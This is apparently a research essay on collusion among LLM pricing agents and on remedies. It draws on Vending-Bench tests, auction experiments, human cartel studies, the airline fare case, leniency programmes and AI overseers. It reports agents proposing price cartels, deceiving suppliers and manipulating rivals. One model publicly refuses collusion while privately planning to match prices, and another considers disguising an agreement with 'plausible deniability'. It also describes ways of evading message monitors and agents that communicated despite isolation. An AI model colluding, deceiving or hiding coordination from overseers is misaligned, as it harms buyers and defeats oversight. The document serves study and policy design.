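The share of vending emails that were misaligned ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate even though the main judge ran on the same model, so the judge doesn't seem to have favored emails from its own model. The misaligned emails from Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 were mostly explicit proposals to collude, while those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were a mix of false claims, manipulation and collusion. The exact ranking is uncertain because some models sent few emails, in one case only 21.

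A model's developer is a poor predictor of how it will behave. The average rates of misaligned emails for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models were 15%, 12% and 11%, but models from the same developer often differed by much more. More capable models weren't consistently more or less misaligned. Among the 12 models that Li and colleagues could compare, there was almost no correlation between how much money a model made when it ran a business alone and how often its emails were misaligned.

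Later tests by Andon Labs also show large changes between versions. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the simulation. By May, Opus 4.8 still joined cartels but less than earlier models did, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs' later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the earlier behavior. In five Arena runs, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did.

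In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and the share about coordination was more than twice as large, which implies at least twelve times as many coordination emails.

In the most recent of these tests, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three models competed in four Arena games. None colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Four games with one set of rivals can't show that these models never collude. Opus 4.8's behavior suggests that the mix of models matters, because a model that accepts proposals but makes none will join a cartel only if a rival suggests one.

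### Proposals without threats

Agents send most of the kinds of messages seen in human chat, but in very different amounts. The right-hand column below covers only the messages quoted in the LessWrong post, which were chosen to illustrate collusion.

| Kind of message | Vending emails | Quoted auction messages |
|---|---|---|
| Price proposals | About 68 emails, including hints and other plans to limit competition | Very common, often with an exact price for each seller |
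| Promises | 525 checkable promises to send money or goods | Common, usually about the sender's own next price |
| Reports of past conduct | Common, especially about payments and deliveries | Occasional, mostly about prices the group has achieved |
| Threats | At most about 46 emails, a total that includes manipulation | None |
| Refusals that object to collusion | Under 1% of emails | None |

The AI sellers in the auction proposed prices explicitly. One wrote, "This round: S1 ask 67, S2 68, S3 68." *How Communication Makes the Difference between a Cartel and Tacit Collusion* found that people in a laboratory wrote less explicitly about price-fixing, and hinted more, when they faced sanctions. The agents weren't told of any fine, so they had less reason to hide what they were doing. Fable 5 still considered hiding it, and reasoned that a pricing agreement could pass as "market stabilization"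 with "plausible deniability".

Agents often reported what they had done, but seldom through the kind of sales reports that helped the lysine cartel. The vending agents wrote mainly about payments and deliveries between themselves, and didn't need such reports to see whether a rival had cut its price. In the auction, a Claude Sonnet 4 seller complained that another seller's "aggressive pricing" was hurting everyone. This resembles the reproaches in Cooper and Kühn's experiment.

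The agents almost never threatened to punish cheating. The auction sellers urged each other to "hold firm" and not undercut, but the quoted messages mention no consequences for a seller that did. The post claims that agents enforced their price floors, but these messages don't show any enforcement. Tran and Yu found no threats in the Qwen traders' messages either. Still, cartels can work without written threats, as Freitag and colleagues' students showed.

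Open refusals are also rare, partly because the codebook defines them narrowly. An agent has to recognize a proposal as anticompetitive and reject it for that reason, so ignoring the email or changing the subject doesn't count. Even an open refusal may not mean the agent will compete on price. According to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, Fable 5 answered one invitation with "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices" while privately planning to match its rivals' prices. Visible refusals were associated with lower prices among Andres and Bruttel's students, but a refusal from an agent that then matches its rivals might not lower prices at all.

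### Whether agents keep their word

A proposal raises prices only if agents act on it. Li and colleagues checked whether agents kept promises to send money or goods, but did not check other promises. Agents kept 33 of the 58 promises in misaligned emails (57%) and 147 of the 467 in neutral emails (31%). All four models with enough promises in both kinds of email to compare kept a larger share of those in misaligned emails.

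This suggests that agents act on at least some of their misaligned emails, possibly because an agent that sells stock to a desperate rival at an inflated price profits from delivering it. But an agent that delivers drinks as promised may still undercut an agreed price, and the study didn't measure whether agents kept to price agreements.

One price agreement broke down almost immediately. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and emailed each other under pseudonyms. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch article, reports that all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. Sol's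 proposal was not what Farrell and Rabin call self-signaling, because Sol had reason to make it whether or not it planned to comply.

Even after Sol cheated, its price was 64 cents above what it paid for each bottle. We don't know whether the emails had raised that price, because there was no matching run in which the same agents couldn't email each other. The 20 simulated years and the LessWrong ranking also lack that comparison. They show that agents are willing to propose collusion, but not how much communication changes prices. Agrawal and colleagues tried to measure that effect by closing the communication channel in half of their sessions. Li and colleagues compared 12 models' profits with and without rivals, and found an average of $1,447 in the Arena and $3,076 when each model ran alone. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the emails, because removing the rivals also removes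 the competition.

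## Closing or narrowing the channel

If messages help sellers collude, stopping the messages should lower prices. How far prices fall depends partly on when the channel closes, because sellers who have already agreed on a price may no longer need to talk. It also depends on what else the sellers can see and do.

### After the chat closes

Fonseca and Normann let six groups of four sellers chat before every period in the first half of a session, then switched the chat off for the remaining 24 periods. The selling price averaged 89.0 with chat and 67.0 afterward, compared with 6.0 in groups of four that had not yet chatted.

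Prices drifted down in the silent half, though one group charged more on average than it had while talking. Because the six groups varied so much, the gap between 67.0 and 6.0 is only borderline significant (p = 0.055). The published average, spread and p-value are consistent with one market collapsing to almost nothing and the other five averaging about 80. If so, closing the chat broke up one of the six cartels and left the others largely intact.

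By the time the chat closed, these sellers had little left to discuss, and their agreement to charge 100 was easy to remember. Each further period at 100 also showed each seller that the others were still complying. Fonseca and Normann connect this to economist Vincent Crawford's argument that talking works by reassuring people about each other's intentions. A group with a record of cooperation can get that reassurance from the record.

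Sellers can also maintain more complicated conventions without much discussion. In five of the markets with chat, they repeatedly took turns charging 99 while the others charged 100, and no one ever broke the rotation. The seller charging 99 served all the buyers that period.

Closing the channel makes it harder for a group to repair an agreement that has broken down. Even with the chat open, groups of four that had fallen below 99 returned to 100 in the next period only 9% of the time, while groups at 100 stayed there 95% of the time. If a silent group has the same 5% chance of slipping in each period and never recovers, it has a 50% chance of still charging 100 after about 14 periods. Closing a channel may therefore lower prices slowly, as agreements fail one by one.

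This delay matters for fines and damages, which courts may base on the difference between the cartel's price and the price after its detection. In these markets that difference is 22 points, but it is 83 points when the cartel's price is compared with the price in groups that hadn't chatted. A cartel fined on the first figure would pay for about a quarter of the harm. Crede found in an experiment on the same problem that this underestimate grows the more stable the earlier cartel was. Prices did not stay high when colluding sellers were rematched with strangers, which suggests that removing the managers involved could help.

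### What an agent remembers

A firm can choose what its LLM agent remembers of a conversation, which it can't do with a person. The agent's agreement with a rival can survive in old messages, in its own notes and in the price history it receives each round. Deleting the messages still leaves the notes and the price history. An agent that sees 20 rounds in which both sellers charged 8 has good reason to expect 8 again, even if it has no record of the deal.

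An agent's notes also affect its prices. Fish and colleagues could shift a GPT-4 agent's next price by editing its plans. But GPT-4 found the most profitable price less reliably without notes, so a rule that required firms to wipe their agents' memories would also make the agents worse at lawful pricing.

Replacing an agent with a fresh copy resembles Crede's rematching, except that a rematched student faces a different person. A new copy of the same model will tend to reason as the old one did and could settle on the same price. In Cahyono's pilots, fresh agents did not compete by default, so wiping everything won't necessarily restore competition.

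Researchers could find out where an agreement is stored by saving the state of a market after its agents have agreed on a price, then running four copies with the channel closed. They would delete nothing from the first copy, the old messages from the second, the messages and notes from the third, and the messages, notes and price history from the fourth. If prices fell only in the fourth copy, deleting old messages would do little to lower prices.

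### Charging for messages

A regulator or marketplace could also leave the channel open but make it expensive to use. Andersson and Wengström tested this in *Do antitrust laws facilitate collusion?* (2007), with pairs of sellers in a repeated market where the cheaper seller won all the customers. Messages were free for some pairs, cheap for others and expensive for the rest. Sellers who had to pay sent fewer messages, but their prices were significantly higher and their agreements were more stable. Harrington and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found the same tendency when sellers paid for each message and when they risked a penalty for agreeing to communicate.

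In *Communication in Games and Decision Making under Risk*, Wengström (2007) offers one explanation based on renegotiation theory. If talking after a breach is expensive enough, the victim may prefer to carry out the punishment, which makes the threat believable again. In the worked duopoly, two rounds at the competitive price of 6 instead of 8 cost the victim 800, so it would rather carry out the punishment than pay more than 800 for a new agreement.

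Wengström acknowledges that this explanation fails in theory once prices move in discrete steps. Andersson and Wengström concluded that their results didn't support it, even though prices moved in the predicted direction. Their later paper, *Credible Communication and Cooperation* (2011), gives it some support. It found that messages sent before a two-stage game significantly increased cooperation only when players could not talk again between the stages. That would make closing a channel after one conversation a poor remedy, since sellers might take that conversation more seriously. However, Cooper and Kühn found the opposite with free text.

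A fee could also make a proposal more believable. Suppose both sellers in the duopoly charge 6 and one proposes 8. A liar who then charges 6.5 gains 850 once, before prices return to 6. An honest seller gains 400 in every round, worth 2,400 at a discount factor of 5/6. With a fee of 1,000, only the honest seller profits from sending the proposal, which solves the problem that Aumann identified. A fee of 100 wouldn't solve it, because a liar would still profit.

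Lee's experiment seems to point the other way because it tested a quota rather than a fee. Sellers who could text only every second round failed to keep their prices up. They could not talk in the silent rounds, however badly they needed to, whereas a seller facing a fee can still pay to send a message when it matters most. Rationing messages therefore looks more promising than charging for them.

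With AI agents, a fee would have two further weaknesses. It affects an agent's choices only if the agent counts it as a cost, which it may not do if the firm pays the bill separately. An agent can also fit a price, a division of customers and a threat into one long message, in which case a charge per message would reduce the number of messages but not the information exchanged.

### Airline fares as messages

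The best-known attempt to narrow a channel involved fare data rather than conversation. In 1992 the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO), which the airlines owned. ATPCO collected nearly every domestic fare and passed the fares to travel agents' reservation systems and to the airlines themselves.

An airline could give a fare a first ticket date, the day when customers could start to buy it. As the Department of Justice explained in *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al., Proposed Final Judgment* (1994), this let an airline propose a price increase without losing a sale. Suppose an airline charged $200 on a route and wanted $220. It could file the $220 fare with a first ticket date two weeks away and keep selling at $200. Rivals could agree by filing the same fare and date, or file a different fare as a counterproposal.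 If the airlines hadn't agreed in time, they postponed the date. A Continental employee wrote that new fares "can be delayed again and again" until every participating airline cooperated.

Airlines used other fields to bargain and threaten. In April 1989, American offered a discount on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended the discount to all of its own flights. American matched it on every flight but attached a last ticket date a few days away. It also filed the same low fares, with the same footnote code and expiry date, between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs. A Delta employee called this "obvious retaliation". Delta limited its discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before they expired. For many travelers, a round trip between Dallas and Chicago then cost up to $138 more.

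The Department of Justice identified more than fifty such agreements. For one of them, an economist estimated that travelers overpaid by at least $11 million in 29 of the 400 markets affected. American denied breaking the law, and the airlines settled without a trial, so no court tested this account. But the American and Delta filings show how sellers can make an offer and a threat using only fares, dates and codes.

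The settlement restricted these signals for ten years:

| Signal | Meaning to a rival | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket date | "I want to charge this much from this day" | Banned |
| Last ticket date | "I'm ready to end this discount" | Allowed for advertised sales, and to match another airline's sale |
| Duplicate or empty footnotes | "These fares are part of one deal" | Banned |
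| Fare that no sensible customer would buy | "I want to charge this much" | Banned if its only purpose was to communicate |
| Real fare increase over a weekend | "I want to charge this much" | Allowed |
| Real fare cut on a rival's important route | "Stop undercutting me" | Allowed |

Before the settlement, an airline could propose a higher fare without risking any sales. Afterwards, it had to sell tickets at that fare for a while and risk losing customers. American's lawyers asked whether an airline could raise fares on a Friday and withdraw the increase on Sunday if its rivals hadn't followed. The Department of Justice agreed that it could, because the airline would risk losing sales for at least 24 hours. Airlines could still negotiate this way. In one example the department accepted, an airline tries a 10% increase, a rival answers with 5%, and both adopt 5% a week later.

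Judging by fares, the restrictions seem to have achieved little. In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, Miller (2010) compared markets that the case was more likely to affect with markets it was less likely to affect. Prices fell during the investigation but rose after the settlement. Multimarket contact, where the same airlines meet on many routes and can retaliate on any of them, became less important and then recovered. Miller concludes that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion. The timing suggests that the investigation restrained the airlines more than the new rules did, but we can't tell from this comparison how high fares would have gone if the investigation had ended without any rules.

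American Airlines also used travel dates as a substitute for the banned dates. The original settlement had allowed travel dates because passengers need them. According to Fox News' *American pays 3m to resolve fare case*, American published some fares with tighter advance-purchase requirements only for future travel dates, which made publishing them less risky. The airline paid a $3 million civil penalty, as the Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004), and agreed to limits on its use of travel dates.

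### When prices carry the message

Even without special codes, public prices let sellers do some of what they would otherwise do by talking. Sellers can see immediately whether a rival has cheated, so they don't need to exchange sales reports as the lysine producers did. A seller can also propose a price increase by raising its own price, though it loses sales until the others follow. In discussing the airline case, a speaker for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that rivals with fast access to each other's prices may use it to reach and police coordination.

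Prices are less useful for conveying a seller's intentions. A rival that sees a price cut can't tell whether it is a punishment or an attempt to win customers, and may respond with another cut. The airlines' footnote codes removed this doubt. Prices are also poorly suited to dividing customers among several sellers. A ban on messages should therefore have the most effect where sellers need to coordinate on something complicated.

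Closing the channel should have the least effect where there are only two sellers. Pairs of people often keep prices up without talking, though larger groups rarely do. Some AI agents have kept prices up without talking even in groups of three or more, and those in Anthropic's pricing game still matched prices after losing their private channel. Removing a channel from such agents may affect the evidence against them more than it affects prices.

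Differences between sellers can also help them coordinate without talking. *Bargaining and Communication in Games* (Andersson, 2008) describes experiments in which people decided whether to enter a market. When entry cost everyone the same, talking helped them coordinate and left consumers worse off. When costs differed, talking had no such effect, because experienced players used the difference as a cue for who should enter. AI sellers with different costs or stock could use a similar cue if each can see the others' costs or stock.

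Firms have also hidden messages in the prices themselves. Harrington and colleagues mention bidders in a US auction of radio spectrum who ended bids worth millions of dollars with a few digits that carried a message. A marketplace for AI agents could make this harder by rounding prices to the nearest ten cents, which would cost buyers almost nothing. But it could hide prices from rival sellers while still showing them to customers only if customers had some way to prove who they were.

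Public statements are even harder to restrict. Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden found in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* that airlines cut capacity only when they communicated publicly about it at the same time. An airline that was only telling investors its own plans should have cut capacity whether or not the others spoke. Regulators can't simply forbid airlines to discuss such plans, because investors have a legitimate interest in them.

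A ban also has to work in practice. In 2026, developers and testers found that agents meant to be isolated from one another were communicating (Anderson, 2026, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*).

### What a ban would lose

Closing a channel also stops messages that help people. Michael London, the only member of the public who commented on the airline settlement, objected that advance notice of lower fares had helped him choose when to travel. The Department of Justice replied in *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al.; Public Comments* (1994) that such notices were too unreliable to be useful. By its own figures, ticket dates had proved wrong 54% of the time. Airlines could still advertise cheaper fares for later travel, as long as customers could buy them immediately. Buyers lost little in this case because the airlines had used the notices mainly to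 communicate with each other.

Agents that share a resource may lose much more when they can't talk. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a set of simulations called GovSim. In one, five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. The agents can catch a total of 50 tons a month forever, which is 10 tons each, but any of them can earn more in the short run by taking more. Most of the models tested emptied the lake, and overfishing was worse when the agents couldn't discuss their catch.

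In both the agreement that saves the lake and a Cournot cartel, everyone promises to produce less. The lake agreement preserves the fish for everyone, but a cartel makes buyers pay more. A filter that blocked every message proposing lower output would block both agreements, and a model trained never to make such proposals might be worse at managing shared water, bandwidth or computing power.

Talking helps less on some other tasks. Anderson reports results from Anthropic in which agents working together found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents did, after adjusting for the amount of text they processed. When people can divide a job cleanly in advance, isolating the agents may reduce performance very little.

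Rival sellers can also benefit buyers by buying supplies together, as some of the vending agents did. Suppose pooled orders cut the unit cost in the worked duopoly from 2 to 1.6. The competitive price then falls from 6 to about 5.73, and the monopoly price from 8 to 7.80. If the sellers would otherwise compete fully, buyers gain from the channel only if the price index stays below about 0.13. If the sellers would charge 7 even without communicating, as the GPT-4 agents did, that limit rises to about 0.61. Collusion therefore easily outweighs even a fairly large cost saving.

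A buying group can also make collusion easier to enforce. If the sellers charge 7.80 and cheating leads only to competitive prices, they need a discount factor of at least 0.53 to sustain collusion. If cheating also ends the pooled purchasing, the cheater's later profits fall further, and a discount factor of 0.43 is enough.

### A full ban or narrower rules

The airline settlement still allowed some communication. Two airlines that sold a joint ticket could discuss its fare, because they couldn't sell it otherwise. Airlines could also say publicly that rising costs would push fares up, provided they gave no dates or amounts for particular routes. ATPCO could no longer show airlines fare changes before sending those changes to the reservation systems, or show them more often than at least one of those systems updated its fares.

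Firms could apply similar rules to their agents. An agent that sets retail prices rarely needs to write to a competitor, so closing that channel would cause little disruption. A separate agent could handle joint orders without being able to see or change retail prices. To prevent sellers from using access to the buying group as a threat, an outside company could run the group and admit every seller on the same terms, whatever prices they charge. Where agents need to talk, a ban on statements about future prices would target the messages that raise prices most.

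Rules about content are difficult to write and enforce, though. The ban on fares "intended solely to communicate" requires a judgment about purpose, which is hard to make about an airline's pricing staff and may be harder to make about a language model. Agents can also propose a price in a single sentence on a channel meant for delivery schedules. A ban on all private messages between two pricing agents is easier to check, because an investigator only has to show that one was sent.

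The case for a full ban on communication between pricing agents is therefore strongest in markets with several sellers who would compete if they couldn't talk. The ban should start before they can agree. A ban may achieve little in a market with two sellers and public prices. For agents that manage a shared resource, it could do more harm than the collusion it prevents.

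## Monitoring messages and punishing collusion

A competition authority or a marketplace can leave a channel open, read the messages and punish sellers who collude. Messages matter to enforcers because competition law targets agreements. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers the agreements that section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits, and also "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination. In *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2020) point out that authorities can't punish firms for high prices without evidence of an agreement. Once authorities have proved an agreement, EU law essentially lets them assume that it caused the loss of competition they observe.

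An agent's messages can therefore be evidence of collusion even when its prices are not. When GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the price floor it had proposed by a cent, the prices could have passed for ordinary competition, but the emails recorded its proposal and the rivals' acceptance. Agents that keep prices high by watching each other leave no such record. Written messages are also easier to collect than a phone call between two managers, if the firms keep them.

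In March 2026, the CMA told businesses to understand the technology behind their commercial decisions. It had just opened an investigation into whether the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through a pricing tool run by CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. That case concerns a shared tool rather than agents that write to each other, but Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, expects UK regulators to look at agents that exchange pricing signals with competitors' agents too. In December, the head of Austria's competition authority, Natalie Harsdorf, said that price-fixing by AI agents or algorithms was already an issue in the United States, according to trend's *Neue Gefahr* (2026).

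Firms probably can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because CMA guidance makes them accountable for what their agents do, even if another company supplied the agent. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as guidance on consumer law, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat a cartel formed by agents. Bristows, another law firm, still advises businesses to monitor their agents and step in quickly if they start coordinating prices. Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) notes that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

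Matching prices may become even weaker evidence of collusion as agents spread. The French competition authority's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026) puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the global market for AI agents. Competing sellers will often use the same model, so more of them may match prices simply because their agents reason alike.

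### Fines and confessions

Experiments that add fines to laboratory markets usually also test leniency for sellers who report their own cartel. Their results show why researchers should measure prices as well as count cartels.

Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, put students in Amsterdam into 52 groups of three sellers. Sellers could charge from 101 to 110 for a unit that cost them 100, and the cheapest seller won all the sales. If all three agreed to talk, they had up to a minute to tell each other which price ranges they found acceptable. In some groups, sellers who had talked had a 15% chance each period of being caught and fined 10% of their revenue. At a shared price of 110, that fine is 3.67 per seller, slightly more than each seller's profit of 3.33 for the period. With leniency, the first seller to report paid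 no fine and the second paid half.

Groups discussed prices in 47% of periods when talking carried no risk, 27% when they risked a fine and 13% when leniency was also available. But average prices in groups that could talk were not significantly different from those in groups that couldn't, whether or not sellers risked a fine. Only leniency lowered prices significantly. It made agreements very fragile, as somebody undercut the agreed price in 97% of cartels, compared with about 75% without leniency.

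*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) found a larger gap between cartels and prices. Participants in Stockholm and Rome played as pairs of sellers, with a competitive price of 3 and a monopoly price of 9. If both agreed to talk, they could negotiate a minimum price but couldn't write freely. Each period, a cartel had a 10% chance of being detected and fined 200 per seller, while perfect collusion earned each seller 180 per period. In one version, a seller who reported the cartel also received the other seller's fine as a reward.

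| | No enforcement | Fines | Fines and leniency | Fines and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs outside a cartel that formed one | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Average price, all periods | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |
| Average price within cartels | 4.97 | 6.14 | 7.02 | 5.34 |
| Cartel members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |

Fines more than halved the rate at which pairs formed cartels, but the average price rose, although that rise is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence that prices rose within cartels is much stronger. Leniency reduced the number of cartels further but left the average price about the same as with no enforcement, so counting cartels alone would overstate how well either policy worked.

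Fines seem to have helped the remaining cartels because they gave sellers a new way to punish cheating. A seller whose partner had undercut it could report the cartel, which cost both of them 200. When only the partner had cheated, 29% of victims reported the cartel. To test this explanation, Bigoni and colleagues kept the fines but removed the option to report. In the Rome sessions, the average cartel price was 5.03 with the option and 3.55 without it. Victims also reported cheaters they would never meet again, so many were probably acting out of anger rather than to protect future profits.

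Leniency worked through distrust between sellers. About 70% of the sellers who undercut an agreement reported it at the same time, before their partner could see the lower price. Pairs rarely formed another cartel after such a betrayal, and the prospect of a long price war may have deterred other sellers from undercutting. The cartel price of 7.02 overstates how well these cartels did, because a report ended the cartel and the price war that followed wasn't counted.

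Rewarding participants for reporting cartels was the only policy that lowered the average price below its level without enforcement. Participants still formed 120 cartels, but they reported 118 of them in the first period. Many seem to have proposed a cartel only to report it and collect the reward.

These sellers could exchange only prices or price ranges, whereas LLM agents can write freely, which may make leniency less effective. Dijkstra and Haan let people communicate freely and found that few cheated on the cartel or reported it. With leniency in place, prices didn't fall even when a cartel paid a fine and broke up. Fonseca and Normann similarly found that prices stayed high after the chat that raised them had ended.

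The size of the fine may matter more than the chance of getting caught. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2014) found that with leniency for those who report, a high fine deterred cartels even when the authority never detected any itself, because sellers feared that their partners would report them. For this to work on AI agents, they would have to treat their firms' fines as losses, have a way to report, and expect that their rivals might report first. An agent told only to maximize sales profit has no reason to avoid a fine.

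### How sanctions change what sellers write

Sellers who risk a fine can also change their wording. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* and its later version, *How Communication Makes the Difference between a Cartel and Tacit Collusion*, compare 23 markets without sanctions to 50 in which sellers risked a fine. In each market, three sellers could chat for a minute before every round except the first. The competitive price was again 3 and the monopoly price 9.

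A fourth participant played the competition authority. Each round had a 10% chance of an investigation, and a seller could also trigger one by reporting the cartel. The authority then decided whom to fine based on what sellers had written in the chat and the prices they had charged, not just on whether they had talked. A competition lawyer later judged every round, and the participants playing the authority earned more when their decisions matched the lawyer's.

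| | No sanctions | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of cartel conduct, judged by the lawyer (0 to 1) | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Average price | 8.84 | 6.64 |
| Share of chat explicitly about fixing prices | 32% | 9% |
| Share of chat hinting at higher prices | 4% | 10% |

The wording figures come from a program that sorted the chats into 25 topics by which words tend to appear together. Andres and colleagues counted a topic as explicit if its ten most typical words included the number 9, the monopoly price. They counted topics built around words such as "higher" or "price" as hints. One of these topics also included words like "quality" and "customer", which suggests that sellers were inventing innocent reasons for a price increase.

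Hints were much less effective than plain proposals at raising prices. When the chat first opened, the average price rose from 6.29 to 8.46 without sanctions, but stayed at 6.03 with them. Among markets with sanctions and similar levels of explicit talk, those with more hinting tended to have lower prices. Hints may still have helped sellers keep prices from falling.

Andres and colleagues estimate that the change in explicit wording accounts for 0.39 of the 2.2 drop in price, or a little under a fifth. That estimate isn't statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09). Most of the drop seems to have other causes, such as sellers avoiding agreements they might have to pay for.

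With sanctions, prices were still well above the competitive level, with an average price index of 0.61. Even in rounds that the lawyer judged free of cartels, the average price was 5.71. Sanctions prevented many agreements but left a good deal of tacit collusion, or at least pricing that looks like it.

Sanctions clearly lowered prices in Andres and colleagues' experiment, unlike in Bigoni and colleagues'. One reason may be that free chat had produced nearly perfect collusion, which left more for sanctions to prevent. Without enforcement, Bigoni and colleagues' sellers averaged only 4.92 on the same scale. Bigoni and colleagues also set a fixed fine for any cartel, whereas Andres and colleagues' fine grew with the sellers' profits. AI agents that can write to each other are more like the sellers with free chat. But if they can also keep prices high without communicating, deterring explicit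 messages may lower their prices less than it lowered people's.

### An AI overseer for AI sellers

Agrawal and colleagues tested monitoring in their double auction, where GPT-4.1 sellers could message each other. They told the sellers that a new system was monitoring their messages and that anyone caught colluding would lose their trading license. A separate AI overseer scored the messages every round from 1 (no collusion) to 4 (high collusion). After the first score of 4, all sellers were permanently limited to messages of five characters or fewer and received a second warning in their prompts.

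In some sessions, the company's chief executive also pressured sellers with a message saying that management was tracking the average price of each agent's trades and would decommission an agent that didn't keep healthy margins. The number of lots and the buyers' gain below are estimates calculated from average prices and profits.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots traded | Buyers' total gain |
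|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $90.52 | $450.60 | about 43 | about $410 |
| Oversight | $86.24 | $364.69 | about 58 | about $800 |
| Pressure | $96.26 | $377.81 | about 23 | about $90 |
| Oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $449.89 | about 28 | about $110 |

Oversight lowered the trade price by $4.28, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two prices don't overlap. The estimates suggest that buyers gained about twice as much with oversight as without it, because they paid less and traded more often. The price with oversight was slightly below the average without a channel, though that difference could easily be chance. This suggests that monitoring a channel can lower prices about as much as closing it.

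The experiment used the warning, the scoring and the message limit together, so we can't tell which of them lowered prices. Sellers may have lowered their prices because the prompt mentioned losing their license, in which case the warning would have worked without the overseer. Or the short messages may have left them unable to agree on prices, in which case a limit from the start would have had the same effect. Sellers kept trying to coordinate after the limit took effect, so the oversight didn't remove their willingness to collude. To separate the effects, researchers would need to run sessions with each measure alone.

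When the chief executive pressured the sellers, oversight made almost no difference to the price. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers put satisfying the boss ahead of avoiding punishment. They also suggest that each seller may have become more reluctant to lower its price. The chief executive's threat concerned the average price of completed trades, not total profit, so an agent could protect itself by refusing low-priced trades even if it lost most of its sales. That doesn't require collusion, and an overseer that reads messages can't prevent it. A regulator might therefore learn more from a firm's instructions to its agent than from the agent's messages.

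### Penalties tied to prices

When agents can't write to each other, an authority has to act on something other than messages. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested three interventions on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the duopoly that Fish and colleagues used for GPT-4. Agents received either the profit prompt or the undercutting prompt, and each combination had seven runs of 300 rounds.

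The first intervention added two sentences to the prompt, saying that an antitrust regulator monitored the market and that sustained high prices might trigger penalties. The second reduced the agents' profits when prices stayed high, without telling them why. The third added a seller that set its price at random near the original competitive price. The table gives the average price index over the last 50 rounds.

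| Intervention | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt | Runs above the Nash price with the profit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

With the profit prompt, the warning removed more than half of the markup and the penalty removed nearly all of it. The warning had this effect even though there were no messages to monitor, which makes it more plausible that the warning also caused much of the effect in Agrawal and colleagues' auction. With the undercutting prompt, prices were already below the competitive level, so enforcement had no markup to remove.

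The penalty depends on how long and how far prices stay above the Nash price:

penalty = detection probability × accumulated overcharge

A seller's overcharge in each round is its markup over the Nash price times its sales. Its accumulated overcharge is 90% of the previous round's accumulated value plus 15% of the new overcharge. When prices are steady, the detection probability is 2% plus 0.8 times the amount by which the price index, averaged over 25 rounds, exceeds 0.2. The probability is higher when prices are rising.

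If both sellers hold the monopoly price, the detection probability settles at 66% and the accumulated overcharge at 24.7, so each pays a penalty of 16.3 per round. That leaves each seller with 17.4 of its 33.8 gross profit, less than the 22.3 it would earn at the Nash price. But with moderate collusion, at a price index of 0.4, the penalty is only 2.2 and each seller keeps 26.9, about 20% more than under competition. The agents didn't take advantage of this, but more capable agents might find the most profitable price given the penalty and stay there.

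A real authority would also struggle to apply this rule, because it would have to know the Nash price, which depends on costs and demand. The rule goes beyond a ban on agreements, since it would penalize sellers for high prices whether or not they had agreed on anything. Adding a seller avoids these problems, but it changes the market rather than monitoring it, and part of its effect is ordinary competition. A third seller also lowers both the Nash and monopoly prices, so the index for that market uses different benchmarks.

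These results all come from one model, with only seven runs per condition. The published significance tests compare the two prompts with each other, not each intervention with the markets that had no intervention. Other models may respond differently, and Anto and Vazquez found in *Oversight is Not Compliance* that the most effective form of oversight varied by model.

### Messages, reasoning or prices

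An overseer can watch what agents write to each other, the reasoning they write for themselves, or the prices they charge.

| What the overseer watches | What it catches | What it misses | What causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Proposals and agreements, sometimes before prices rise | Tacit collusion, careful hints, unknown channels | Joint buying, failed or unprofitable proposals |
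| Stated reasoning | Plans that agents don't share with rivals | Motives that agents don't write down | Cooperative thoughts that don't affect prices |
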